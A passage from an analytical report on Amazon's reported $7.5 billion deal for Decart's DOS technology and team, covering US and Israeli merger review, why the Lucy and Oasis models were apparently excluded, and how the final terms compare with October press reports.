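The size of the Decart deal is also new. *Amazon nabs SF startup Adept’s cofounders to bolster AI efforts* (Bensinger, 2024) reports that Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million in March 2024 when it hired much of the leadership and staff of Inflection AI. That was a very large sum for this type of deal at the time, and Amazon's reported price for Decart is more than 11 times as high. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took an interest in the Inflection deal because Microsoft had obtained much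 of what a buyer would want without a formal takeover.

### How regulators can review the deal

In the United States, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large acquisition and then usually wait 30 days. The rule covers purchases of assets as well as shares, and the basic threshold is roughly $130 million, far below $7.5 billion. If the agencies want more information, they can issue a second request, which often adds months. They can also sue to block a purchase that may substantially reduce competition, or to undo one after it has closed.

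Job offers and non-exclusive licenses generally don't require this notice. That is why deals like Adept's raise suspicions that they were meant to avoid a review, and why the Justice Department has been looking at Nvidia's arrangement with Groq. There is less reason to suspect this of the Decart agreement, because Amazon is buying technology outright and has said publicly that it needs regulatory approval. A license would have been the more obvious choice if Amazon had mainly wanted to avoid a review.

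An exemption may apply to foreign assets with few sales in the United States, so the location of Decart's code and patents could matter. Press reports disagree about whether Decart is an Israeli or an American company.

Israel's Competition Authority can also review the deal. Israeli law treats the purchase of most of a company's assets as a merger, and the companies must notify the authority if their sales in Israel or their share of a market are high enough. Amazon's sales there are presumably large, but Decart's are undisclosed. The Israel Innovation Authority regulates the transfer abroad of technology it helped fund, and may require a payment. Whether Decart received such funding is not public. A purchase through Annapurna, which has long had engineers in Israel, might allow Amazon to keep the technology there.

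The most plausible competition objection, that Amazon could withhold DOS from rival clouds or stop supporting Google's chips, is not very strong. Chip makers supply their own compilers, and Gimlet Labs and Qualcomm's Modular sell comparable software. Nobody has shown that a major cloud company relies on DOS, though regulators can check Decart's customer list, which isn't public. They might welcome the purchase if it helped Amazon compete with Nvidia, the far larger supplier of AI chips.

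### Lucy and Oasis

Bloomberg's source said that Amazon was not buying Decart's AI models, which include Lucy and Oasis. Amazon's announcement is consistent with this, since the only product it names is DOS, but Amazon has not said that the deal excludes the models. It could, for example, have a license to use them that neither company has mentioned.

Neither company appears to have explained what will happen to the models. Before the deal, visitors to Decart's website could try Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3, and developers could build on its platform. Decart could keep these services running with a small staff, sell the models to somebody else, or shut the services down. Running the models is expensive, and improving them would require researchers, whom Amazon is hiring. A buyer for Oasis would get a trained model but would have to find people to develop it further.

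Lucy's known users, mainly streamers and advertising companies, could replace it fairly easily, but a robotics company that has built its training process around Oasis would find that harder. Unless Amazon agrees to take over their contracts, these customers will have to rely on what remains of Decart.

If Decart kept the models, its founders would own most of a company that makes world models while working full-time for Amazon, under a promise not to start a competing business. That promise might not cover a company they already own, but they would have little time to run it. Without any announcement about Decart's future, a sale or gradual shutdown is more likely than an ambitious new start.

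Huxiu interprets the exclusion of Oasis as bad news for world models. The founders had placed their greatest hopes in Oasis, and the article calls it ironic that Amazon bought nearly everything except what seemed most fashionable. Huxiu treats the price AMD paid for World Labs as a reference point for similar companies and suggests that their valuations are under pressure.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. If Amazon had thought Oasis was worth several billion dollars, it would probably have tried to include it. Decart has also published no revenue from the models, which makes a high valuation hard to defend. But Huxiu acknowledges that other world-model companies were still raising money, so investors had not abandoned the field. The omission shows at most that Amazon did not want Decart's models at the price Decart would have asked.

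A simpler explanation is that Amazon's chip division, Annapurna, led the purchase and had no use for a video product. Globes reports that Amazon will integrate Decart's technology into its Trainium and Inferentia chips. Annapurna can do that without taking over a service for streamers, which would need customer support and rules on how users may alter other people's faces.

Having the team also makes owning the models less valuable to Amazon. The researchers who built Lucy and Oasis know how they trained them, including what worked and what didn't. If Amazon later wants a live video model, they can build a new one designed for Trainium from the start, though they might have to avoid reusing code or data that Decart still owns. Models also lose value quickly. Lucy 2.5 replaced Lucy 2 after six months.

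Amazon may also have left out the models to reduce its legal risk. Developers need enormous amounts of video to train such models, and the owners of the footage may object. Amazon would have had to examine where Decart's training data came from, and leaving out the models would have made that less urgent. This is speculation, but it would explain the omission even if Amazon thought highly of Oasis.

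A lack of interest in the products is the most likely of these explanations because Annapurna's role, the best evidence for any of them, supports it. This explanation also fits a milder version of Huxiu's view, since a chip division would have been less willing to ignore Oasis if the model had been earning a lot of money.

### Comparison with the October report

The Wall Street Journal's story of October 11 turned out to be right about the buyer and close on the price.

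| | October 11 report and coverage | Agreement of November 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Amazon | Amazon, reportedly through Annapurna Labs |
| Object of the deal | Decart, presumably the whole company | technology behind DOS and the team; models reportedly left out |
| Price | about $7 billion | about $7.5 billion, unconfirmed |
| Form of payment | not reported | shares, or cash and shares |
| Founders | no commitment reported | joining Amazon, reportedly for five years |
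| Timing | possibly soon | signed 43 days later |
| Rival bidders | another could still appear | none publicly known |
| Place of work | not reported | still not reported |

The biggest difference is the scope of the purchase. The Journal's sources may have been right in October that Amazon intended to buy the whole company, since Calcalist later reported that the two sides had changed the legal structure during the talks. If so, Amazon ended up paying about the same or slightly more for less. The models may have contributed very little to the original price, or the $7.5 billion may include later payments that the October figure left out.

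*אמזון רוכשת את דקארט הישראלית ב-7.5 מיליארד דולר* (גלעד, 2026) mixes up the two prices. It gives the price as $7.5 billion and the increase in Decart's value as about 75 percent in five months, but the 75 percent is based on the October price of $7 billion. At $7.5 billion the increase is about 88 percent, and by November six months had passed.

The team's place of work is missing from the reports, which is surprising because people close to Decart blamed Anthropic's withdrawal on a dispute over it. Annapurna already employs engineers in Israel, so Amazon could let the team stay in Tel Aviv without setting up a new center. The founders probably settled this before accepting five years at Amazon, but no report confirms that they did.

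### Status in early December 2026

The deal was still awaiting regulatory clearance on November 30, according to Peddie. Amazon had signed a contract but did not yet own the technology, so Huxiu's report that day that the transaction was complete was premature.

Globes had expected Amazon to announce the purchase at re:Invent, which began on November 30, but the announcement came a week earlier. The terms are not known to have changed since, either at the conference or because of a regulator.

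If Amazon and Decart notified the US authorities on the day of the announcement, the standard 30-day waiting period would end on December 23. Companies often take a couple of weeks to file, so it is more likely to end in January, even if the authorities don't ask for more information. Such a request, known as a second request, would delay the closing until well into 2027.

Until then, Amazon and Decart must operate as separate businesses. They can continue the joint work on Trainium that they began in 2025, but Amazon can't direct Decart's engineers as if they were its employees or take control of the DOS customers. The founders' five years probably start when the deal closes. If it closes in January 2027, the founders could leave Amazon with their full payment in January 2032.
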